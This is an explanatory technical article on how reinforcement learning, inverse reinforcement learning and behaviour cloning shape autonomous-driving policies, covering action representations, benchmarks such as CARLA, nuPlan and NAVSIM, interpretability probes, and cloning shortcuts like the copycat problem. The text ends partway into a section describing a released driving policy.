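# How reinforcement and inverse reinforcement learning encode driving behaviour in learned policies

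## What a driving policy is and the three ways to train one

A driving policy is the part of an automated car's software that turns what the car observes into what it does next. For a long time engineers mostly wrote policies by hand, as conditions and responses, but many now train them instead. A trained policy is a neural network, a function with a very large number of adjustable weights, and the training procedure changes the weights until the outputs resemble good driving. An early example is ALVINN, a road-following system from 1989 that passed a coarse camera image and laser range readings through 29 hidden units to an output layer that set how sharply to turn, as Kapse recounts in *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (2026).

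A programmer can find out whether a hand-written driving policy stops for pedestrians by reading the line of code that handles them, but a trained network has no such line.

### A car, a junction and a pedestrian

A car is approaching a junction at 40 km/h. A van is parked close to the corner, and just past it a pedestrian waits near the kerb, half hidden. The car that the policy controls is called the *ego vehicle*.

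The *observation*, written $o$, is whatever reaches the policy at that moment: camera images, perhaps laser range measurements, the car's own speed, an instruction from the navigation system such as "turn left". The *action*, $a$, is what the policy puts out in reply. Dosovitskiy, Ros and colleagues (2017), in *CARLA*, the paper that introduced a widely used driving simulator, made it three numbers per step: steering, throttle and brake. Newer policies more often output a *trajectory*, a sequence of future positions and speeds covering the next few seconds, and leave a conventional controller to work the wheel and pedals. (Reinforcement learning textbooks use the same word for the full record of states and actions in an episode. In driving it usually means the planned path.)

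The car's observation at the corner leaves out much of what matters. In *Towards Intelligible Human-Robot Interaction*, Chen, Huang and Chen (2026) model almost exactly this scene, with a pedestrian who may or may not be standing behind an obstacle. Their *hidden state* contains whether the pedestrian exists, the pedestrian's position, velocity and acceleration, and some behavioural parameters, such as how near the car must come before the pedestrian starts to move. The car observes only whether a pedestrian is visible, where that pedestrian is if so, and whether there has been a collision. The camera image can be the same whether the pedestrian is about to step out or is waiting for a friend.

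Driving is also sequential. Slowing down now changes which actions are available a second later, and edging left opens up the view past the van. The standard model for such problems is the *Markov decision process*, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a probability for each next state given the present state and action, a reward, and a discount factor. When the policy receives only observations that depend on the state, and not the state itself, the model is a *partially observable* Markov decision process, or POMDP. Researchers differ on which parts of the state they treat as hidden. In *HyPlan* (2025), the planner observes where other road users are when nothing blocks the view, but never observes where they are going.

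A textbook solution to a POMDP keeps a *belief*, a probability for every possible hidden state. In *Assistive Decision-Making for Right of Way Navigation at Uncontrolled Intersections* (2025), the belief is $b(s) = P(s \mid h_t)$, where $h_t$ is the history of actions and observations so far. A Bayesian filter updates the belief at each step. Chen and colleagues had to add a mechanism to keep belief in the hidden pedestrian from fading just because the car repeatedly saw no one behind the obstacle. Many learned policies keep no explicit belief and use only a short stretch of recent input. The *NAVSIM* (2024) benchmark, for instance, supplies the current camera frames and at most three earlier ones, covering 1.5 seconds, so a pedestrian who walked behind the van two seconds ago no longer appears in the input.

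The *policy* is a conditional probability distribution, $\pi(a \mid o)$, which gives the probability of each action $a$ given the observation $o$. At the corner, it might assign 0.70 to easing off, 0.25 to holding speed and 0.05 to braking hard. How a network represents such probabilities over continuous steering or whole trajectories depends on its output format. A *deterministic* policy puts all the probability on one action. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) conditions the policy on the full state, which is the usual textbook simplification, but a car has only $o$.

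To say that one policy is better than another, someone has to score them. A *reward* $r_t$ is a number attached to step $t$, and the *return* is the discounted sum over the drive:

$$G = \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t r_t, \qquad 0 < \gamma \le 1.$$

The *discount factor* $\gamma$ sets the weight given to later rewards. Reinforcement learning looks for the policy with the highest expected return, which is the return averaged over the policy's random choices and everything uncertain about the world.

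Suppose the policy acts ten times a second and is approaching a pedestrian who may step out. Easing off loses 3 points of progress immediately, while holding speed risks a collision five seconds later that scores −100. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the collision weighs $100 \times 0.99^{50}$, or about 60 points, so easing off has the better expected return whenever the chance of the pedestrian stepping out is above roughly 5%. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the collision weighs only about half a point, so holding speed has the better expected return even if the crash is certain. (A real policy could also brake later, which complicates the calculation.) The 5% threshold is not a hand-written rule but a result of the rewards, the timing and the discount factor, and changing any of them moves it.

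### Copying, inferring, optimising

*Behaviour cloning* treats driving as a prediction problem. The training set consists of pairs, each an observation $o_i$ and what a human driver did next, $y_i$, and training looks for the weights $\theta$ that make the average mismatch smallest:

$$\min_\theta \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathcal{L}\big(y_i, \pi_\theta(o_i)\big),$$

in the notation of Yang, Wang and colleagues' *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026). No reward appears anywhere. If the copying works, the policy slows at the kerb about as often as the recorded drivers slowed in scenes that looked similar, whatever their reasons were. It also takes over their omissions. The person who drove the simulated car for *End-to-end Driving via Conditional Imitation Learning* (2017) tried to avoid hitting cars and pedestrians but ignored traffic lights and stop signs. No amount of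 faithful copying could have extracted a red-light rule from those recordings.

*Inverse reinforcement learning* (IRL) uses the same kind of recordings to work out a reward under which the human driving would score well. A second step then trains a policy on that reward, or uses it to pick the best of a list of candidate trajectories. IRL is attractive because a reward might carry over to places nobody recorded. For example, a penalty for passing close to people at speed applies just as well to someone standing on a traffic island. But usually, more than one reward fits the recordings. A driver who slowed at this corner may have slowed for the pedestrian, for the blind spot behind the van, or to make the turn. *Towards learning-based planning* (Karnchanachari, Geromichalos and colleagues, 2024) reports that maximum-entropy IRL, an established approach, has typically relied in driving on features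 that researchers chose by hand.

The third source is a reward that someone writes down, which *reinforcement learning* (RL) then optimises by trial and error, usually in a simulator. Dosovitskiy and colleagues used a reward with five terms. Speed and distance travelled towards the goal increased it, while collision damage, overlap with the pavement and overlap with the opposite lane reduced it. Their policy trained for 10 million steps, roughly 12 days of non-stop driving, which they considered little for the field. No term covered waiting pedestrians, so the policy could learn caution at the kerb only from collision penalties. No term covered traffic lights either, and every car in the experiments was allowed to ignore them.

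Developers often combine these sources. Yang and colleagues describe a two-stage method in which a policy first clones human driving and then is trained further on another signal, such as a reward. The second stage often includes a penalty for drifting too far from a fixed reference policy.

### One network or several parts

A policy network can replace more or less of the car's software. A *modular* system divides driving into parts, which Kapse lists as sensing, perception (finding objects and lanes), prediction of what others will do, planning, and control. Sometimes only the planner is learned, and its observation is then a list of objects with their positions and speeds. Planning is often divided further into choosing a route, choosing a manoeuvre such as yielding, and computing the trajectory. Hu, Chang and Wang (2025), in *A Review of Learning-Based Motion Planning*, find that developers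 mostly confine learned components to the upper levels and keep conventional methods underneath as a safety layer.

The modular driver that Dosovitskiy and colleagues built for comparison had a hand-written local planner with five modes: follow the road, turn left, turn right, go straight through the intersection, and stop for a hazard. The car stops for a pedestrian if the planner switches to the fifth mode, and a person can find and edit the rule for that switch. But the rule depends on the perception network's output. If the network labels a pedestrian as part of a van, the rule isn't triggered, and every later stage works from the same mistake.

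An *end-to-end* system is trained as a whole to turn sensor data into a trajectory, or into steering and pedal commands. Early systems had almost no recognisable internal stages, but Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* that the label now means something else. UniAD, an influential network from 2023, has separate stages for detection, tracking, mapping and prediction, all organised around the final plan. An engineer can look inside such a network and see that it has detected a pedestrian, but the step from detection to slowing down is still encoded in learned weights. Guan and colleagues also warn that joint training can lead a network to rely on shortcuts, such as the car's current speed, and neglect the camera images.

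If a policy outputs a trajectory, other software can check it against the road edge and the predicted positions of pedestrians before the car follows it. A steering command alone provides much less information for such a check.

### Open-loop and closed-loop tests

An *open-loop* test feeds the policy the observations from a recorded drive and compares its output with what the human did. The policy's output doesn't affect the next observation, which also comes from the recording. These tests are easy to run and repeat, but they are a poor measure of driving. If the recorded driver held speed past the van and the pedestrian happened to stay put, a policy that slowed down is counted as wrong. According to *NAVSIM*, about 75% of the scenes in nuScenes, a popular dataset, involve trivial straight driving, and a small network reached state-of-the-art error on that dataset even though it received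 only the car's own motion and so had no information about pedestrians.

In a *closed-loop* test, the policy's actions change what it observes next, so small errors can build up. These tests generally run in simulation, which needs some way to determine how the other road users behave. Replaying their recorded movements works until the ego vehicle departs from the recording. After that, they keep moving as if it were still where it was in the recording. Learned traffic models can react to the ego vehicle, but *ReactSim-Bench* (2026) points out that the further it strays from the recording, the less the situation resembles anything in their training data.

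Open-loop and closed-loop tests can rank the same policies differently. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared published results for seven policies and found a rank correlation of −0.36 between distance from the human path, an open-loop measure, and the closed-loop driving score. A perfect predictor would give −1, and with only seven policies, −0.36 is indistinguishable from zero correlation. UniAD had the smallest distance of the seven but the second-worst driving score.

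Four test beds matter for the evidence on learned driving, and a good way to tell them apart is by what the pedestrian at the kerb would do in each.

**CARLA** is a set of rendered towns with simulated cameras. Its pedestrians wander, prefer pavements and crossings, and try to avoid cars. Policies are usually tested on it with Bench2Drive, a set of 220 short routes that each contain one awkward situation. *Comfortably Stuck* (2026) describes Bench2Drive as now the default closed-loop benchmark for end-to-end driving. The driving score multiplies the share of the route completed by a factor for each offence: 0.50 for hitting a pedestrian, 0.60 for hitting a vehicle and 0.70 for running a red light. A policy that finished every route but ran one red light on each would score 70 out of 100, but its success rate would be zero because that measure counts only routes without infractions.

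*Waymax* (Fu, Gulino and colleagues, 2023) replays or re-simulates nine-second scenes from Waymo's recorded traffic. It is built for speed and does not simulate cameras, so the policy receives object positions. The experimenter can restrict what the policy sees, for example to hide a pedestrian behind a van, and can choose what controls the pedestrian. Waymax measures collisions, leaving the road or the route, progress compared with the human driver, physically impossible motion, and distance from the recorded path.

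**nuPlan** draws on 1,282 hours of human driving in four cities and offers both open-loop and closed-loop modes. In its reactive mode, other cars brake for whatever is ahead of them, but pedestrians replay the log whatever the ego vehicle does, because Karnchanachari and colleagues judged them too uncooperative to model. The closed-loop score covers collisions, staying on the drivable area, direction of travel, progress, time to collision, speed limits and comfort, but not red lights. Results also depend on the traffic model. When *nuPlan-R* (2025) replaced the simple reactive cars with learned ones, hand-written planners lost some of their advantage and learned planners did better.

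**NAVSIM** sits in between. The policy gets one look at real camera images and commits to a four-second plan, and nobody in the scene reacts to it. The score is

$$\text{NC} \times \text{DAC} \times \frac{5\,\text{EP} + 5\,\text{TTC} + 2\,\text{C}}{12},$$

where NC stands for no at-fault collision, DAC for staying on the drivable area, EP for progress, TTC for time to collision and C for comfort. Hitting the pedestrian zeroes the whole thing. A dummy policy that just held its speed and heading scored 79% on the raw recordings, against 91% for the humans, so the developers removed the easy scenes, and the dummy fell to 22% while the humans rose to 95%. (They also removed scenes where the human scored badly, which explains some of the rise.) A second version added terms for traffic lights and direction of travel, and a second stage whose synthetic observations depend on what the policy did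 in the first.

NAVSIM's score correlates with closed-loop driving much better than distance does. Across eight policies, Wang and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.90 between NAVSIM's score and Bench2Drive's driving score. The main exception was SafeDrive, which had the best collision and road-keeping marks of the eight but came fifth in closed loop. Wang and colleagues attribute this to penalties for driving too slowly. That explanation is plausible but weak, because they also say that the version of Bench2Drive used for these scores counts slow driving in a separate measure.

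Suppose the law requires the car to give way to the pedestrian at the corner. The traffic code states this as a rule, but the policy only assigns a probability of 0.70 to easing off. That probability came from other people's driving, an estimate of what those drivers wanted, or a reward made of a few weighted terms. More training might raise it to 0.999 in this scene, but someone would still have to show what it is in untested scenes. If the behaviour is encoded in learned probabilities, it is unclear where anyone could add a rule or how they could check that the car follows it.

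## How a policy represents driving as probabilities over actions

The last layer of a policy network outputs a list of numbers. The designer decides before training what those numbers represent, such as 91 possible commands, a range of steering angles, or a set of complete paths past a parked van. Some formats cannot express that the car should go left or right but not in between, no matter how much human driving the network learns from.

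### One command at a time

The easiest format to picture is a grid. In *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (2025), an action pairs one of 7 accelerations with one of 13 steering-wheel angles, which makes 91 combinations. A network can emit one number $z_k$ for each combination, and a function called the *softmax* turns these into probabilities:

$$\pi(a_k \mid o) = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{91} e^{z_j}}.$$

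Raising one $z_k$ raises the probability of that command and lowers all the others. To draw an action, the software generates a random number between 0 and 1, adds up the probabilities in order, and selects the command at which the total first exceeds that number.

The softmax never outputs exactly zero, so even full acceleration towards a pedestrian has a small probability. But because each command has its own entry, a designer can exclude some of them. *Action Space Reduction Strategies for Reinforcement Learning in Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes *action masking*, a filter that temporarily disables illegal or irrelevant actions before the policy selects one.

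The 91 probabilities have to be joint, with each one covering a combination of pedal and wheel actions. Suppose half the drivers who meet an obstacle brake in a straight line, and the other half hold their speed and swerve. A network with separate outputs for pedal and wheel learns a probability of 0.5 for braking and 0.5 for swerving. If the software samples the two independently, the car holds its speed and goes straight a quarter of the time, even though no driver did that.

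A grid also limits the car to the commands on it. In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) found that their simulated cars struggled to stay aligned with the road because the grid had only sharp turns. The researchers replaced some of the sharpest angles with gentler ones, down to 2 degrees.

Continuous controls avoid this. A *Gaussian* policy outputs a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$ for each control, and the software draws $a = \mu + \sigma\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is standard bell-curve noise. The network now defines a probability density, so only a range of steering angles, not an exact angle, can have a probability above zero. The bell curve also gives some probability to angles beyond the wheel's limits. *Graph-based Prediction and Planning Policy Network (GP3Net) for scalable self-driving* (2023) instead uses Beta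 distributions, which stay within fixed limits. The network outputs two parameters for each of two distributions, one for steering and one for a combined pedal value from −1 (full brake) to 1 (full throttle).

### The obstacle with two ways round

In a hypothetical example, an obstacle sits in the middle of the lane. Half the recorded drivers passed with their car's centre 1.5 m to the left of it, and half passed 1.5 m to the right. Any path within 1 m of the middle hits the obstacle.

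A network that outputs a single position and trains on squared error minimizes that error by predicting the average position, which is 0. This prediction is always off by 1.5 m, so its mean squared error is 2.25. Choosing the left path would give a squared error of 0 half the time and 9 the other half, or 4.5 on average. The network therefore steers into the obstacle, and more recordings of the same kind only bring its prediction closer to 0. If 70% of the drivers had gone left, the average would be 0.6 m to the left and the car would still crash. Training on absolute error doesn't solve the problem either, because with an even split every position between the two paths has the same average error of 1.5 m.

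A single Gaussian has the same problem. The best fit has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.5 m, so its peak lies on the obstacle and about half its samples hit it. A *mixture* of two Gaussians, one centred on each path with a standard deviation of 0.2 m, hits the obstacle less than 1% of the time. A grid can also do this by assigning a probability of 0.5 to each of two separate cells.

### Whole trajectories

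Some planners score a list of candidate trajectories. VADv2 scores a large fixed vocabulary of trajectories and samples from it, according to *DIVER* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2025). The softmax works as it does on the grid, with one entry per trajectory. In *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving*, Gagvani, Namikas and colleagues (2026) built a planner that generates 50 new candidates for every scene. A scoring network predicts each candidate's average distance from the path the human took, and the planner picks the candidate with the lowest predicted distance. The planner doesn't use probabilities, though a softmax could turn its scores into them.

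Song and colleagues argue that planners that output several candidate trajectories, typically six, tend to collapse onto one, because each training scene has a single recorded path and the training objective rewards putting all the probability there. Their derivation treats every scene as unique. If the data contain many near-identical obstacles that drivers passed on different sides, the same objective should split the probability between the sides. But real scenes are seldom that alike, so the concern is reasonable. Gagvani and colleagues train only the five candidates nearest the human path in each scene, so the other 45 candidates can remain different.

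Other planners build the trajectory piece by piece, much as a language model builds a sentence. Each piece, or *token*, stands for a position or a short movement. Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), who adapted a vision-language model to driving, write the probability of the whole trajectory as a product:

$$P(\tau \mid o) = \prod_{t=0}^{T} P\big((x_t, y_t) \mid o, (x_0,y_0), \dots, (x_{t-1},y_{t-1})\big).$$

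The software draws the first position, feeds it back in, draws the second, and so on. At the obstacle, the first position might be left or right with probability 0.5 each. After the software draws "left", the later probabilities all depend on that choice, and "keep left" might get 0.99 at each of the next five steps. The full left-hand trajectory then has probability $0.5 \times 0.99^5$, or about 0.48. If the software drew the six positions independently, the path would zigzag across the obstacle.

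According to Yang and colleagues, planners built on large pretrained models usually output tokens and train on their likelihood (the subject of the next section), while more traditional networks tend to regress continuous positions.

*Diffusion* planners start from random noise and turn it into a trajectory. The method in Fan, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Drive As You Like*, is typical. Training takes a recorded trajectory $x^{(0)}$, adds noise to get $x^{(t)}$, and asks the network $\mu_\theta$ to recover the original, given the scene $C$:

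$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\,\big\| \mu_\theta(x^{(t)}, t, C) - x^{(0)} \big\|^2 .$$

To generate a trajectory, the software starts with pure noise. It then repeatedly has the network predict the clean trajectory, moves part of the way towards that prediction, and adds a little fresh noise.

The planner is also trained with squared error, so it averages left and right at first, then moves to one side as the noise shrinks. In the obstacle example, if the noisy position is $x$ and the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$ (ignoring a scaling factor), the best possible prediction is $1.5\tanh(1.5x/\sigma^2)$. Take $x = 0.5$, slightly left of centre. With heavy noise, $\sigma = 3$, the prediction is 0.12 m, close to the average. With light noise, $\sigma = 0.5$, it is 1.49 m, almost exactly the left-hand path. The sample's small offset from centre determines the side, so a different random start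 could have led to the right-hand path.

A diffusion planner produces trajectories but does not give the probability of each one. Computing that probability would require summing over every sequence of noise that could have ended in the same trajectory, which is infeasible in practice. In *flow* models, which are closely related, the network outputs a velocity that carries the noise to a finished trajectory. These models allow an exact calculation in principle, but it has to track how the flow stretches and squeezes space at every step, which takes a lot of computation.

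Some reinforcement learning methods need these probabilities because they compare how likely a trajectory was before and after an update. Fan and colleagues estimate them by sampling trajectories, fitting a Gaussian to the samples, and calculating the probability from that Gaussian. This is practical, but it brings back the problem at the obstacle. If half the samples go left and half go right, the fitted Gaussian gives its highest probability to the path down the middle, which the planner never produces.

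### What 0.70 means

At the junction with the half-hidden pedestrian, the policy assigned a probability of 0.70 to easing off. The meaning of that probability depends on how the policy learned it.

If a cloned policy gives easing off a probability of 70%, that figure is an estimate of how often the recorded drivers eased off in similar scenes. The drivers who didn't ease off weren't necessarily careless, since some of them may have seen things the camera didn't capture.

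In a policy trained by reinforcement learning, part of the spread of probability across actions is left over from exploration. Training keeps some randomness in the policy so that it tries other actions, which may score better, and developers often add a small reward for that randomness. A remaining probability of 0.05 for hard braking may only mean that training stopped before it shrank further, and it doesn't mean that hard braking is right one time in twenty.

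In a planner that scores candidate trajectories, the probability given to each one may be only a relative score. Three trajectories with scores of 2, 1 and 0 get softmax probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Doubling all the scores changes the probabilities to 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02, although the ranking and the evidence behind it stay the same.

If a policy first copies humans and then trains on a reward, its probabilities blend these readings and probably have no single clear interpretation. None of these readings makes 0.70 a 70% chance that easing off is safe or lawful.

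### Sampling or taking the top action

The car can take only one action at a time. The software can *sample* an action according to the probabilities or always take the most probable one.

Sampling from a policy reproduces the full spread of its actions, including unwanted ones. If a policy gives hard braking a probability of 0.05 and samples a new action ten times a second, the chance that it brakes hard at least once within three seconds is $1 - 0.95^{30}$, or 79%. At the obstacle, a policy that samples left or right separately at each step weaves and makes little progress to either side until its position makes one direction more likely. Sampling a whole trajectory and following it for a while avoids most of these problems.

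Always taking the most probable action removes the noise, but it also removes every minority behaviour, cautious or reckless, and exaggerates small differences. If 49% of drivers in some situation carried on through an amber light, the policy always stops there, whereas at 51% it would always carry on. The car can still switch back and forth between left and right if the most probable action changes from one plan to the next.

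The most probable action isn't always easy to find. For a Gaussian it is the mean, which is the worst choice available at the obstacle. For a token planner, choosing the most probable token at each step can miss the most probable trajectory. For example, "brake" might have probability 0.40 as a first token and lead to four equally likely continuations, so each full trajectory has probability 0.10. "Left" might have probability 0.35, but with one continuation that follows it 90% of the time, so that trajectory has probability of about 0.32. Step-by-step selection would still choose "brake" because it compares only the first tokens.

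A diffusion planner does not produce a ranked list of actions from which to take the top one. With these and other policies, developers can sample several candidates and have a separate scorer choose one, which Yang and colleagues class as refinement at test time. The scorer then also shapes the driving, so testing the policy without it tests different driving behaviour.

### Looking for "stop at red" inside the network

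All these formats describe the output. Training does not require the network to have a single unit that switches on at a red light and makes the car stop, so a person checking for that rule may not find such a unit. Training compares outputs with targets or rewards, and very different arrangements of weights can give the same outputs.

A single unit may also respond to several facts, because a layer can represent more facts than it has units. Suppose a layer has two units and must represent three facts: a red light, a stop sign and a braking car ahead. It can assign each fact a direction, with the three directions 120 degrees apart: $(1, 0)$, $(-0.5, 0.87)$ and $(-0.5, -0.87)$. The first unit then changes with all three facts, and no unit represents the red light alone, but later layers can still tell the facts apart as long as they rarely occur together. Researchers call this *superposition*,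 and they call a unit that responds to several unrelated things *polysemantic*.

Researchers usually untangle such a layer with a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that rewrites the layer's activations $x$ as $x \approx Dz$, where $z$ usually has more entries than $x$ but only a few are non-zero at a time. Ideally, each entry, or *feature*, corresponds to one recognisable thing. A simpler tool, the *linear probe*, tests whether a weighted sum of activations predicts some fact about the scene.

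Several groups applied these tools to driving networks in 2026 and found traces of traffic lights. In *Interpreting Driving World Models with Spatial Block-Sparse Features*, Tao, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied three networks that combine video prediction with driving. They trained seven kinds of dictionary on the activations, then tested whether the resulting features showed if a light was red or green and if a car was parked or moving. With the larger training set, average accuracy on these two questions was between 0.69 and 0.76, where guessing gives 0.5, so the information is present but imperfectly captured. Single dictionary units did worse at locating lights, cars and roads in the image.

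A network can encode information that doesn't affect its driving, so other experiments changed the input. Gagvani and colleagues used an image editor to turn green lights red while keeping the car's speed history and route the same. In the example they show, a small set of features shifted strongly and the planned trajectory changed from driving on to a full stop. In *What Do They See?* (2026), Panda, Maia and colleagues erased objects one at a time from 210 street scenes and gave the images to Alpamayo 1, a vision-language driving model. Erasing a red light moved the average planned path by 0.76 m, compared with 0.23 m for a green one. This is consistent with the model responding to red lights, but the measurements are noisy. In one scene the most influential object was a tennis racket, and only 5.7% of objects kept the same importance rank across three random seeds.

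Red lights affect the plan, but the evidence that a particular feature encodes the red-light rule is weak. Gagvani and colleagues took the features that responded most to edits such as a red light, an added stop sign or an added pedestrian, and manually increased their activations. If a feature encoded the rule, increasing its activation should make the car brake. Braking changed in the expected direction in 61% of cases, compared with about 50% by chance, and the correlation between a feature's response to the edit and its effect on braking was only 0.17.

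Motzkus and Bernhard (2026), in *Driving the Wrong Way*, examined GTRS, a planner with separate outputs including predicted collisions, progress and traffic-light compliance. They found that a feature that responds to a car close in front also influenced the traffic-light output. The likely reason is that a car close in front often means a queue at a junction in recorded traffic. This shortcut usually works, but it doesn't help the first car to arrive at a red light.

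Motzkus and Bernhard also switched off three features that seemed to do harm. The overall driving score rose from 0.50 to 0.59, compared with 0.52 for the unmodified planner. The planner kept to its lane better and had fewer collisions, but made less progress. Traffic-light compliance barely changed, from 0.9987 to 0.9989. The intervention did control the planner's behaviour, but it seems to have made the planner more cautious in general rather than corrected how it follows a specific rule. Tao and colleagues prevented simulated crashes in two hand-picked scenes by changing features linked to cars and to roads. Their edits were 10.3 and 2.5 times as large as the activations they altered, so it's hard to say that they changed only one concept.

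Expectations about other road users may be easier to find and change. In *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving*, Jeon, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes to read where nearby vehicles would be one to four seconds later from a cloned policy, a reinforcement-learning policy and a traffic-prediction model. Before collisions, the signal for the dangerous vehicle became strong mainly in the last second, too late to avoid the crash. When the researchers altered the internal prediction for another vehicle, the ego vehicle's plan, also read by a probe, changed in about 60% of cases for all three networks. But they had trained the two policies only on scenes without traffic lights, so for those policies the experiment provides no evidence about red lights.

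Many vision-language driving models write out their reasoning before they plan. In *More Than Meets the Eye?*, Song, Huai and colleagues (2025) tested whether the plan depends on that text by training versions of the same models with different parts of the input or output missing. Leaving out the written reasoning changed the planning scores only slightly, while leaving out the car's own motion and the navigation data caused large drops. A version with no camera images and no reasoning planned as well as the complete one, or better. A sentence such as "the light is red, so I will stop" is therefore weak evidence that the light caused the stop.

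## What a policy learns by copying human drivers

For a policy that outputs probabilities, behaviour cloning measures the mismatch with the recorded driver in a specific way. Training runs the network on each recorded observation $o_i$, looks up the probability it gave to the driver's action $a_i$, and adjusts the weights to raise that probability. The quantity to minimise is the average *negative log-likelihood*:

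$$\min_\theta \; -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \pi_\theta(a_i \mid o_i).$$

The penalty is close to zero when the network gives the recorded action a probability near 1, and it grows without limit as that probability approaches 0. Foster, Block and Misra analyse this version of cloning in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024). In their theory, the "expert" is whoever made the recordings and need not be skilled.

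### Seven rolling stops out of ten

Suppose 70% of the recorded drivers roll through a certain stop sign and 30% stop (the figures are invented). If the network gives rolling through a probability of $p$, its average loss at that sign is

$$-\big(0.7 \log p + 0.3 \log(1-p)\big),$$

which is lowest at $p = 0.7$, where it equals 0.61. A network that stopped 99% of the time would have a loss of 3.23, so training would push it back towards breaking the law. A perfect clone that samples its actions rolls through seven times in ten, and one that always takes the most probable action rolls through every time. Recording more drivers only makes the estimate of 70% more precise.

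The rate also depends on what the network can observe. If drivers stop whenever there is cross traffic and the cameras show it, the clone learns one rate for junctions with cross traffic and another for junctions without it. If a branch hides the sign, the clone averages over every junction that looks the same, including those where nobody has to stop.

### How small errors build up

Even a very good cloned policy is accurate only in situations like the recorded ones. If it drifts half a metre towards the kerb, it reaches a position the human drivers seldom occupied, where its next action is less likely to be right and may take it further off course.

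*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) gives the classical bounds. A drive has $T$ steps, each with a cost between 0 and 1. Let $e$ be the rate at which the clone's action differs from the expert's, averaged over the states that the *expert* visits. The clone's total cost exceeds the expert's by at most $T^2e$. With $e = 0.001$ and $T = 100$ (ten seconds of driving at ten decisions a second), the clone's extra cost is at most 10.

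Along the expert's path, the clone makes $100 \times 0.001 = 0.1$ mistakes per drive on average. In the worst case, these mistakes all fall on the first step, so one drive in ten begins with a mistake, and the car never recovers. Each of those drives has a total cost of 100, so the average over all drives is 10. Less contrived cases give lower figures. In a sequence-prediction example that Ross and colleagues cite, the formula for the expected number of mistakes gives about 4.7 with the same numbers.

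Their remedy is DAgger, short for dataset aggregation. The first round is ordinary cloning. In each later round, the current policy drives, the expert labels every state the policy reached with the action the expert would have taken, and a new policy trains on all the data so far. The training set gradually comes to include the states that the policy's mistakes lead to, along with the expert's actions in those states.

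If a policy disagrees with the expert at rate $e$ on the states the policy reaches, the extra cost is at most $uTe$, where $u$ is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately. When the cost just counts disagreements with the expert, $u$ is at most 1 and the bound is $100 \times 0.001 = 0.1$, a hundredth of the figure for cloning.

That comparison somewhat overstates DAgger's advantage. An error rate of 0.001 is harder to reach on the learner's own states, because they include unusual ones. DAgger's full guarantee also adds a constant that doesn't shrink with $e$, and it needs a number of rounds that grows nearly in proportion to $uT$. If the cost measures something physical, such as being in a ditch, one wrong action can add cost at every remaining step. Then $u$ is close to 100, and the bound returns to about 10. *Toward the Fundamental Limits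 of Imitation Learning* (2020) proves that in the worst case no algorithm beats the $T^2$ growth, even if it can query the expert.

More recently, Foster and colleagues showed that the growth in $T$ need only be linear when cloning uses the log-likelihood loss, the expert is deterministic, and the policy uses the same weights at every step, as driving networks do. But a fleet of human drivers varies, and for experts who vary, the growth is quadratic again unless mistakes are recoverable. The main results also assume that some setting of the weights reproduces the expert exactly, which is doubtful for a network that sees one camera image when the driver had mirrors and a memory.

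Cloning can do worse when the controls are continuous. A clone almost never matches the expert's steering angle exactly, so how often the two disagree isn't a very useful measure of error. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that errors can grow exponentially with the length of the drive, even in systems that look benign. Plain cloning avoids this if the expert's data are spread widely enough around the usual path.

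Having a person label thousands of moments from a drive they didn't control is slow and expensive. In the current driving systems that Yang and colleagues survey, the teacher is more often a stronger planner, a larger model or a slowly updated copy of the policy itself.

### Copying the car instead of the driver

Apart from compounding error, a clone may learn the wrong rule even on the recorded road. If a driver waits 30 seconds at a red light, a recording at ten frames a second has 299 frames in which the right action is to stay put and one in which it is to pull away. The rule "if stopped, stay stopped" is right in 99.7% of those frames, but a car that follows it never leaves the junction.

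*Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) calls this the *inertia problem*. In the closely related *copycat problem*, a policy that receives its own recent history learns to repeat its previous action. When copying an input reproduces the recorded action exactly, this shortcut correctly solves the training problem, so no amount of extra data removes it.

The clearest recent measurement comes from a drone study, *Aero-VPA* (2026), in which a cloned controller picked the same manoeuvre as the expert in 98% of held-out frames but completed none of its 60 missions. Replacing the controller's last command with one from another frame changed its output by 0.85 m/s, while replacing the camera image or the goal in the same way changed it by 0.01 m/s. The controller was mostly copying its last command and barely using the camera or the goal. When the last command was withheld,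 it copied its measured velocity instead, and DAgger did not remove the shortcut on the expert's frames either. A car has different dynamics, but its commands also change little from one frame to the next.

Driving networks pick up other false cues. Jeon and colleagues removed random vehicles from simulated scenes, which should make driving easier, but the policies drove worse.

One fix is to hide the input that the policy relies on too heavily. According to *Physics-Grounded Causal Auditing of End-to-End Driving Planners* (2026), the planners PLUTO and PlanTF do this during training by masking the car's own state or deleting the vehicle in front. Hiding the car's state permanently is unattractive because a planner needs the car's speed.

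*Target points* cause a similar problem. These are positions on the planned route, some distance ahead, that the navigation system supplies to show the policy where to go. Steering towards a point is easier than interpreting a camera image, so the network learns to do that, and the car follows the point even when it lies off the road. *Hidden Biases of End to End Driving Models* (Jaeger, 2023) found that this habit also helps the car recover from steering errors, since a car that has drifted left will turn back towards a point in its lane. Correctly placed points therefore provide some of the recovery behaviour that cloning lacks.

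### The py123d_garage recipe

In November 2026 the research group KE:SAI released py123d_garage v0.2, a driving policy designed around these two shortcuts, along with its data, code and full training procedure. KE:SAI's *Learning to Drive in a Day* (2026) describes a network of 68 million parameters that takes the front camera image, another from one second earlier, the car's speed and, optionally, target points 40, 60 and 80 m ahead. It trains on about 1,800 hours of public driving data in under a day on one machine with eight GPUs.

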